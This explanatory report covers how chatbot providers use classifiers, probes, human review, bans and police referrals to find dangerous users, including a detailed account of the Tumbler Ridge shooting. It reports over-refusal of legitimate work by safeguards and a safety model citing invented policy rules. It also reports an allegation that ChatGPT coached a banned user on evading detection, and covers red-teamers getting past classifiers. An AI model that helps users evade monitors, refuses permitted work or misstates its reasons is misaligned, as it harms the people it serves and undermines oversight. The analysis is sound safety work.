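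All three models had F1 scores between 79% and 83% on two public test sets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that the detector flags), and is high only if both are high.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The explanations gpt-oss-safeguard writes can also include invented material, such as rules that are not in the policy, so reviewers should not assume that an explanation gives the real reason for a decision.

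### A cheap filter in front of a stronger model

Running a reasoning model on every message would cost too much, so providers first run a cheap filter that scores each message. The filter sends the messages that look suspicious to the reasoning model, which decides what to do about them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, describes such a design for detecting content related to biological weapons. A filter first checks only whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the reply by category of biological threat, if any, and determines whether the user may see it.

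Providers set the filter to pass on too many conversations rather than too few. The stronger model can clear a harmless conversation, and the user may never notice, but it can't catch a harmful one that the filter didn't pass on. OpenAI chose a setting that would catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

Anthropic's results show how much money this saves. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

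| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The design that needed the least computing power used about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a further check. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the system cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe had sent on. Anthropic measured these rates in a month-long "shadow deployment" on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the new system ran alongside the one already in use.

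The cost saving is the most convincing of these results. The gain in robustness is much less certain, because testers found one serious weakness in the cheapest design in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the rate for the design above it in the table. The results also depend on who does the testing, since experts from outside the paid testing programme got past the two-classifier design more thoroughly than anyone in the programme had.

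The fall in refusals is also smaller than it sounds. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on the method. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19 conversations. Those classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the 2026 paper's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries. Compared with that version, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, and the two designs in the middle of the table refused even fewer queries.

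### Blocking now or flagging for later

To block a harmful answer, a system has to identify it before the user has read it. This is difficult because chatbots show their replies a few words at a time, and a harmful reply can begin with the same sentences as a harmless one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one solution for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes, and if they detect a worrying pattern, the reply pauses on the user's screen. Another check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the reply continues or stops.

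When a system flags a conversation for later review, the provider has more time to check it. The provider can use a slower model, include the rest of the conversation, and ask a person to look at it. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the reply has gone out, to keep the chatbot fast. The disadvantage is that the user already has the answer by then.

Wrongly blocking an answer and wrongly flagging a conversation also have different consequences. A user notices a blocked answer at once and can rephrase the question or complain. When a conversation is wrongly flagged, a stranger may read it without the user knowing, so the user can hardly object.

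Blocking is little use when the danger lies in the user rather than in the answer. If the man with the noisy neighbour asks when people usually leave for work, the reply tells him nothing dangerous, and withholding it protects nobody. Only a flag could bring the conversation to someone's attention. (A flag does not guarantee action, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.)

A provider can also use the score to change how the chatbot replies to a user in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it considered better at handling them.

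### Why long conversations are harder

Suppose the man complains about the dog on Monday, asks about his neighbour's job on Wednesday, and asks how well sound carries at night on Friday. Each message has an innocent explanation, so a detector that scores messages one at a time may rate them all low. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tests its models on conversations about violence and self-harm that follow this pattern.

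The simple remedy is to score the whole conversation after every message, but a system that started from the beginning each time would process 5,050 messages in a 100-message conversation, instead of 100. Engineers can avoid much of this work by storing earlier calculations. The detector must still give worrying lines the right weight when there are only a few among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Long use also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a person who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag each week. Among a billion such users, about ten million would be wrongly flagged each week.

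Providers therefore also use signals from the account, namely earlier flags and patterns of behaviour, to judge the user rather than one message. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines signals from several conversations. Accounts that pass certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also makes its model refuse more and gives its monitors more context, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

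An account's history can show that a user keeps retrying blocked requests. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor OpenAI introduced in 2025 blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, but that the tests did not cover users who tried again in different words. Someone who keeps trying may eventually get through, but will also have more blocked requests on their account than most ordinary users would.

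These signals can't help much when a person writes only one revealing message, or when the provider can't connect their activity to a single account. They can also compound an error. A security researcher whose early questions set off false flags may get stricter treatment and more refusals from then on. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves both attack and defence.

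There is less public evidence about how well these systems work. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, and it reports further gains for GPT-6 Astra. Both results measure how safely the chatbot replied, not what share of dangerous conversations the monitors found.

### Published error rates

The ChatGPT agent card gives unusually direct figures for the accuracy of its detectors. The biology filter had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it passed on was not about biology. The reasoning model that checked the filtered content had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so it missed about one harmful case in six, and about a third of the cases it flagged were acceptable.

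The reasoning model's test was deliberately hard. It included cases that an earlier version of the model had missed and borderline cases that biology experts had labelled by hand, so error rates on ordinary traffic could be much lower. OpenAI says it preferred high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and accepts that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

An outside test shows the same trade-off in a newer system. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models on harmful requests that they should refuse and harmless ones that they should answer. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it let through about half as many. But it also failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include both refusals by the model itself and blocks by the monitors.

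Providers' reports of how much they block are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" in computer security than those on earlier models. The additional blocks could be stopping attackers, legitimate professionals, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can obstruct harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also warned that the system might interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security.

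Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is similarly ambiguous, because some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. But nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the system wrongly refuses, can't be much above one in 2,000.

None of these figures measures recall on real conversations, and for the rarest harms it may be impossible to measure directly. To calculate recall, a provider would have to know how many harmful conversations its system missed. It could have people check a random sample, but if one user in a million is planning an attack, a sample of a million users would contain only about one. Providers therefore test their detectors on cases they have collected or written themselves, which may not resemble the conversations the detectors miss.

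### The arithmetic of rare harm

Precision depends on the detector and also on how common the harm is. If r is the recall, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate (the share of all users who are really dangerous), then:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The fraction is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, divided by the total share it flags, whether correctly or by mistake.

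In an example with made-up rates, a chatbot has 1 billion users, and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. A detector with 90% recall flags 900 of them. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1 million harmless users. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are planning violence, is therefore about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100.

The detector seems accurate, but there are so many harmless users that its rare mistakes outnumber its correct flags. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million harmless users (a false positive rate of about 0.00009%).

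Suppose a stronger model then checks everyone the detector has flagged. If it has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 1%, and errors that are independent of the detector's, it keeps 810 of the 900 true flags and about 10,000 of the million false ones. Precision rises to 7.5%, so still only about one in 13 of the remaining flags is correct, but there are now few enough for people to review. At ten minutes per case, a million flags would take more than 80 people a year of full-time work, while 10,800 would take one person roughly a year. However, the two stages together miss 190 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

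### Two detectors often make the same mistake

This result is too optimistic because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If a novelist asks for help with a murderer's monologue and the detector flags it because it reads like a real threat, the stronger model will probably flag it too, especially if the provider trained both on similar examples. The 1% false positive rate might hold for ordinary users' messages, but the only harmless messages that reach the stronger model are those the detector has already misclassified.

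If the stronger model wrongly kept 20% of these cases instead of 1%, 200,000 false flags would remain, and precision would be about 0.4% rather than 7.5%. The overlap also has a benefit, because a threat obvious enough for the detector to catch will often be obvious to the stronger model too. Together they might catch more than 810 of the dangerous users.

Cunningham and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their own systems. They compared the scores that different detectors gave to thousands of attempts to get forbidden answers. The scores from two classifiers matched more closely than the scores from a probe and a classifier, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining a probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe uses the model's activations rather than the text, which may be why it makes different mistakes.

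Anthropic makes use of this difference by averaging the two scores. In its design that uses the least compute, the probe counts for 55% of the final score for a suspicious exchange and the classifier for 45%. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

### How many users show signs of distress?

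Suicidal thoughts are far more common than plans to attack someone, so an equally accurate detector would be wrong about a smaller share of the conversations it flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

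ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people a week, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) pointed out. The share for psychosis or mania comes to about 560,000 people. At the same rates, the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026 would include about 1.8 million people in the first group and 840,000 in the second.

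The detector from the example above, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would do far better here. Its precision would be about 57% at a base rate of 0.15% and about 39% at 0.07%, compared with 0.09% for violence at a base rate of one in a million. A provider could therefore have a useful system for finding suicidal users and an almost useless one for finding attackers, even if both had the same recall and false positive rate.

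OpenAI also reported that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The suicide figures for users and messages aren't directly comparable because the user figure counts only explicit signs.

OpenAI warns that all of these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that for events this rare "even small differences in how we measure them" can matter a great deal. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among 800 million users, a false positive rate of just 0.1% would wrongly flag about 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate for psychosis or mania. The system may also miss people, since some hide their distress or express it in ways it doesn't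 recognise. OpenAI's post does not explain how the estimates allow for either kind of error.

Experts don't always agree on such conversations either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging the replies rather than the users' state of mind, but people who label examples for a detector will sometimes disagree too.

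A later figure from OpenAI counts bad replies rather than users in distress, so it doesn't show whether the number of distressed users has changed. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, forecast that the share of replies breaking OpenAI's mental health rules would fall from about 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to about 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. To make the forecast, OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also used only conversations from people who let the company train on their data, and those who refuse may well include some with the most sensitive things to say.

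## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

After software flags a conversation, the provider has to decide whether to close the case, restrict the account, alert someone close to the user, or contact the police. OpenAI has published several posts since August 2025 describing how it makes these decisions.

### Human review

According to OpenAI's April 2026 policy, the company's trained staff assess a flagged exchange alongside the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, with limited access to information about the user.

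The reviewers consider whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and, separately, whether the user may commit violence. Someone who asks for twenty insulting messages to send to a former partner is breaking the rule against harassment but may pose no physical danger. If a user describes a growing obsession with a colleague, a reviewer might worry about the colleague even though the user may have broken no rule.

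If the conversation breaks no rule or the risk looks low, the reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it a lower priority. If the conversation looks more worrying, the reviewer can pass it on for a more detailed review. OpenAI says context matters because automated systems may pick up a sign of danger "without fully capturing intent or nuance". For example, if the man with the noisy neighbour had made the same exaggerated complaint twice last month, a reviewer would probably take his latest message less seriously.

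Even good reviewers mostly see what the company has decided to look for. In early 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A user could have become more and more delusional over several weeks without any of their conversations reaching a reviewer.

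People also read chats that no safety system has flagged. Leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show that, separately from safety review, people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. The documents also show that these prompts can include sensitive personal information.

### A small team with too much to read

OpenAI presents a small review team as a way to protect users' privacy. In a post about its legal dispute with the *New York Times* over access to users' chats, OpenAI said it planned to fully automate the detection of safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might then reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

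But a small team can also fall behind. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, a US journalism non-profit, describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One woman who did this kind of work felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

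This is plausible because reading a million messages at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for eight people. Reading the conversation around each message, as OpenAI's policy requires for flagged cases, would take much longer.

Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose 1,000 flagged conversations arrive each day and reviewers can read 900. After 30 days, 3,000 conversations are waiting. If reviewers read them in order of arrival, a new one waits more than three days, which may be too long if someone plans to act the next day.

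The team could read the conversations with the highest risk scores first. Reviewers would see obvious threats quickly, but they might never get to a dangerous conversation with a middling score, because higher-scoring ones would keep arriving. They can correct the software's mistakes only in the conversations they read.

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the delay, but more people would read private conversations. A more precise detector would reduce both the delay and the intrusion, since reviewers would have fewer harmless conversations to read.

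### Ended chats, pauses and bans

In October 2026 OpenAI announced some responses milder than a ban. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the chat showed signs that someone was fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ended several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI might temporarily pause the account.

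Wrongly ending a single chat does little damage, because the user can start another. But for some users the mistakes could add up. If a crime writer had 300 chats about murder a year and the system wrongly ended one in 100 of them, she would lose about three a year, which might be enough for a pause.

For more serious violations, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The April policy says OpenAI has zero tolerance for using its tools to help commit violence, and aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban.

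Users can appeal against these decisions, but they may never know that a reviewer read their conversation if the reviewer dismissed it. An appeal also cannot undo a report that the police already have.

A ban also has a drawback for safety, because the provider can no longer see what the person is planning and the person can move to another company's chatbot. A ban may be enough to stop a fraudster whose fraud depended on the chatbot, but it does much less to protect the intended victim of someone who already owns a weapon.

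Users can report a chatbot's harmful replies, but they may not hear back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form for reporting content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and reported harmful content from ChatGPT. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

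Twenty reports from one invented user are a small sample. If we treat them as independent, one response in 20 is consistent with a true response rate as high as about 25%. OpenAI might also have acted on some reports without replying. Even so, a child who reported something frightening and heard nothing would have little reason to report anything again.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

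OpenAI sometimes alerts a parent instead of banning a teenager in despair, because a ban would not get them help. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. If OpenAI's system and its trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. It shares only what the parent needs to know to keep the teenager safe.

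Human review helps to keep false alarms from reaching families. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 untroubled teenagers each week, and its errors were independent from week to week, about 5% of untroubled teenagers would be flagged at least once in a year. Reviewers could stop most of these false alarms before a parent saw them, but the review would also delay alerts about teenagers in real danger, who may need help quickly.

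Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. OpenAI said in October it was working on a similar alert for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

These alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and moves those it believes are under 18 into a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Adults it has moved by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. But OpenAI can correctly identify a user as 15 and still not know whom to contact if the child is in danger.

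OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with parental controls and stronger built-in protections, building on its earlier work to alert parents to signs of distress, according to giga.law's *OpenAI Announces 'ChatGPT for Teens' with Safety Protections*. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk after testing it extensively and finding that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

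That is a serious verdict on the whole product. To decide how much to rely on its alerts, a parent would need to know how many real crises trigger an alert, how long the alert takes to arrive, and how often a harmless chat triggers one.

An alert can also go to the wrong person. A teenager may be in distress because of something a parent has done, and alerting that parent could make things worse. The reviewer may be able to recognize this, but only if the teenager has mentioned it in the conversation.

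Adults can avoid this problem by choosing who is notified. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need more support. A user could name a sister rather than a husband, for example. This depends on users naming someone before a crisis, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name.

### When do providers contact the police?

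OpenAI has changed its published test for contacting the police. *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, says that the company sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. The team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At that time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy.

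The April 2026 policy adds a stage before referral. If a case shows signs of potentially serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk using "structured criteria", which the policy does not describe. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

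The policy then loosens this test. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, but there may still be "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". This is a lower standard than the original test, under which the risk itself must be imminent and credible, not just potential.

The difference matters in a case like the man with the noisy neighbour. Suppose he writes that he has had enough, asks when the neighbour is usually alone, and then stops using the chatbot. He has identified a target but mentioned no weapon or date. A reviewer who needed all three would not refer the case to the police, but one following the flexible criteria might. Reasonable reviewers could disagree, and OpenAI has not said how likely or imminent an attack must be for a case to qualify.

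OpenAI had good reason to loosen its test for reporting users to the police, since it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack without reporting the shooter. But a looser test means more people who were never going to hurt anyone will have to explain themselves to the police.

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Let p be the probability that the user will attack someone. Let W be the harm done by a wrongful referral, and M the harm that a correct referral prevents on average. Referral does more good than harm on average if:

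p > W / (W + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct referral prevents 100 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes. The provider should then refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. For people just above that threshold, about 99 referrals in 100 would be wrong. If the police could stop only one in ten of the attacks they heard about, that ratio would fall from 100 to 10, and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

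People who agree about the facts of a case can disagree about whether to refer it, because they may give different weights to a death, a night in a cell, and the privacy of everyone else who uses the chatbot. Requiring a threat to be "credible" doesn't settle that disagreement. The right threshold also depends on what the police do with a referral, which a provider can learn only by following up.

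The April policy, like the earlier one, mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. For suicidal users, OpenAI relies on crisis lines and encouragement to seek help. A police visit might save someone who is alone and has already taken an overdose. But it could also frighten a person who only wanted to talk, and if users expected such visits, some would stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot.

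Other providers' rules are harder to compare. Anthropic reported the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office, but her message named a target and a weapon, so it would meet almost any standard for reporting. We can't infer from this case how Anthropic handles vaguer threats.

The privacy policies of Google, Microsoft and Meta let the companies disclose users' data when they believe this is necessary to protect people from harm. These clauses allow a company to contact the police but don't commit it to doing so at any particular level of risk. Users can't tell from the policies which words would lead to a referral.

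### How many people do providers report?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to an October 30 post quoted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day. Over the quarter, it is about one referral for every six million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

It is hard to tell whether this number is high or low. Rijo points out that the post doesn't give an earlier total for comparison, the number of users or conversations the referrals came from, or the countries and agencies that received them. It also doesn't include how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges.

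Systems that differ greatly in accuracy could produce the same total number of referrals. Suppose 1,000 people using the chatbot were about to attack someone, and 100 of OpenAI's 200 referrals concerned these people. Half the referrals would be right, but OpenAI would have missed 90% of the attackers. If there were only 25 such people, and 20 of the 200 referrals concerned them, OpenAI would have found 80% of the attackers, but 90% of the referrals would be wrong.

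Arrests and charges would only partly distinguish these possibilities. The police may arrest someone who never meant what they wrote, or find too little evidence to charge someone who did. And if a police visit persuades someone to give up a plan, nobody can be sure they would have gone through with it. A provider could at least count clear mistakes, such as referrals that were prompted by a passage from a novel or led police to the wrong person.

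The number of child-safety reports is far larger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content. These reports went to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs to receive reports of child sexual exploitation.

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, whereas OpenAI chooses whether to refer a threat of violence. Abuse material is also usually easier to judge, because an image of abuse is illegal in itself, while a reviewer assessing a threat has to predict what someone will do. The two counts therefore don't show that one kind of harm is hundreds of times more common on ChatGPT than the other.

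The child-safety figure is also not a count of offenders, since one person can be the subject of several reports. It may rise as detection improves, even if abuse does not. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, in November 2026 the company released a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

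The police can also contact the company first. Authorities sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI made more than seven times as many referrals in the next three months, so in urgent cases it probably initiates contact more often than the authorities do.

OpenAI has promised to publish more information in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first edition, covering July to December 2026, should appear in early 2027. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other threats to community safety. It will also describe policy changes and give anonymised examples and "relevant data".

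OpenAI has not said which data it considers relevant. As Rijo notes, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts, or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. A second count of referrals would show whether the number is rising, but readers would need to know what happened after the referrals to judge their quality. Comparing companies would also require other providers to count referrals in the same way.

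### Referrals that became public

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news stories in support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

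The police held him for 54 days. He was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The arrest doesn't establish whether the accusation is true. The referral may have saved a child's life, or an innocent man may have spent almost two months in custody because of what he typed to a chatbot. Counting back from the farmer's release puts the start of his detention around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter that its figure of 200 covers.

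The other story, from the television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can badly frighten its victims and may precede violence, but it does not necessarily involve a violent plot. If OpenAI counts such cases among its successes, its referrals may cover a wider range of behaviour than the phrase suggests.

The Florida woman's messages to Claude are themselves the alleged crime, while the Brazilian farmer's messages are supposed to show what the farmer was going to do next, which is harder to prove. Neither an arrest nor a charge means that a court has found the person guilty.

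These cases are also a poor guide to how referrals usually turn out. OpenAI chose the two stories it linked to, and reporters are more likely to hear about an arrest than about a police visit that ended after a short conversation. Someone the police questioned by mistake may prefer not to tell anyone.

The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies matters beyond the Brazilian case because investigators, like classifiers, need both sides of a conversation. If a user types "Yes, let's do it that way," the police need to know whether the chatbot had just suggested a scene for a thriller, a way to calm down, or a way to hurt someone.

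The chatbot's replies could hurt or help the accused. They might show that he carried on after the chatbot urged him to stop. But they could also show that he had asked for a story, or that the chatbot had introduced the violent idea and he had gone along with it.

A provider may have a privacy reason to send as little of a conversation as possible. That makes sense for the first warning, when the police mainly need to know who is in danger and where, but less sense once the messages become evidence. Cheon and colleagues distinguish between warning the police and prosecuting, and the same distinction could apply to how much of the conversation is sent. A few alarming lines may justify a visit to check on a child, but a court deciding whether to keep the father in custody should see the whole conversation.

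## What happened in the Tumbler Ridge case?

The best-documented case of a dangerous chatbot user is that of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, at the age of 18, she killed eight people and then herself.

OpenAI and the people suing it agree on this outline. They disagree about why OpenAI didn't call the police, who made that decision, and how to describe ChatGPT's responses to her. OpenAI has described its decision in a letter to the Canadian government and in court filings. The plaintiffs' account is in complaints that no court has yet tested, and some details come from unnamed sources in news reports.

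### June 2025: the flag and the ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. But they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

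*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to one of the lawsuits, the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be the name of a category that also covers much vaguer messages, so it does not necessarily mean the system found that she had a plan.

Several OpenAI employees urged senior leaders to alert the authorities, and some read the shooter's messages as a sign that she meant to commit real violence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team saw a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. The plaintiffs claim that company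 leaders vetoed this recommendation (Claims Journal, 2026). A later complaint says they rejected it twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose department handles public relations. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but has no direct knowledge of it.

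Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon says the investigators and legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. OpenAI has since told the court that Altman was not involved either. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but does not say what the investigators recommended.

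The investigators' alleged view and the company's stated reason could both be accurate. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and a person can pose a credible threat without planning to act soon. The attack came eight months later, so a reviewer who thought it wasn't imminent may well have been right. If so, the threshold was at least partly at fault, because it excluded serious threats that weren't imminent.

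### The second account

OpenAI has a system for recognising people it has banned for violent activity when they try to open new accounts, but it didn't recognise her. O'Leary says the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The complaint alleges that she told ChatGPT on the new account that OpenAI had deactivated her old one over violent content. ChatGPT then coached her on avoiding detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), and she went on discussing mass murder with it for months. If this is accurate, no one at OpenAI noticed that she had identified herself in writing as a user it had already removed.

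The allegation about avoiding detection first appeared in the magazine *Mother Jones* in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. The complaint made public in December quotes the chat, which is much better evidence because OpenAI holds the complete logs and could easily expose an invented quotation.

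The two sides also disagree about updates that OpenAI made to its models in the autumn of 2025. The plaintiffs say the updates made violent content easier to get. OpenAI says they made it harder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a small outlet's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI says the shooter received a series of "safe-completion" responses, which stay within safety limits without necessarily refusing outright. It says she complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

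A fall that large suggests she found ChatGPT less useful or less enjoyable after the updates. It doesn't mean she had become less dangerous, because she may have taken the same questions to another company that didn't know about her earlier ban. She also hadn't stopped using ChatGPT completely, since according to the complaint it last sent her a message on the day of the attack.

### The attack and OpenAI's disclosure

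On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant and wounded 27 people.

The next day, OpenAI employees met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening an office in Canada. They did not mention the account, according to a statement from Premier David Eby's office. The *Globe and Mail* reported the statement, and The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooters ChatGPT history* quotes it. On February 12, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

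The employees discussing an office may not have known about the account, and the police were the right people to tell first. But OpenAI had banned this user over violent content the previous June, and it apparently had no direct contact at the RCMP when it connected her to the attack.

By February 21, OpenAI had publicly confirmed that it flagged and banned the suspect without making a referral, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team on February 24. They told the company to improve its safety measures quickly or the government would force it to by law, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026).

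In O'Leary's letter, sent two days after the meeting, OpenAI said it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. By then it was using the more flexible referral criteria that it later set out in its April policy. The company promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use, and direct users in distress to local helplines.

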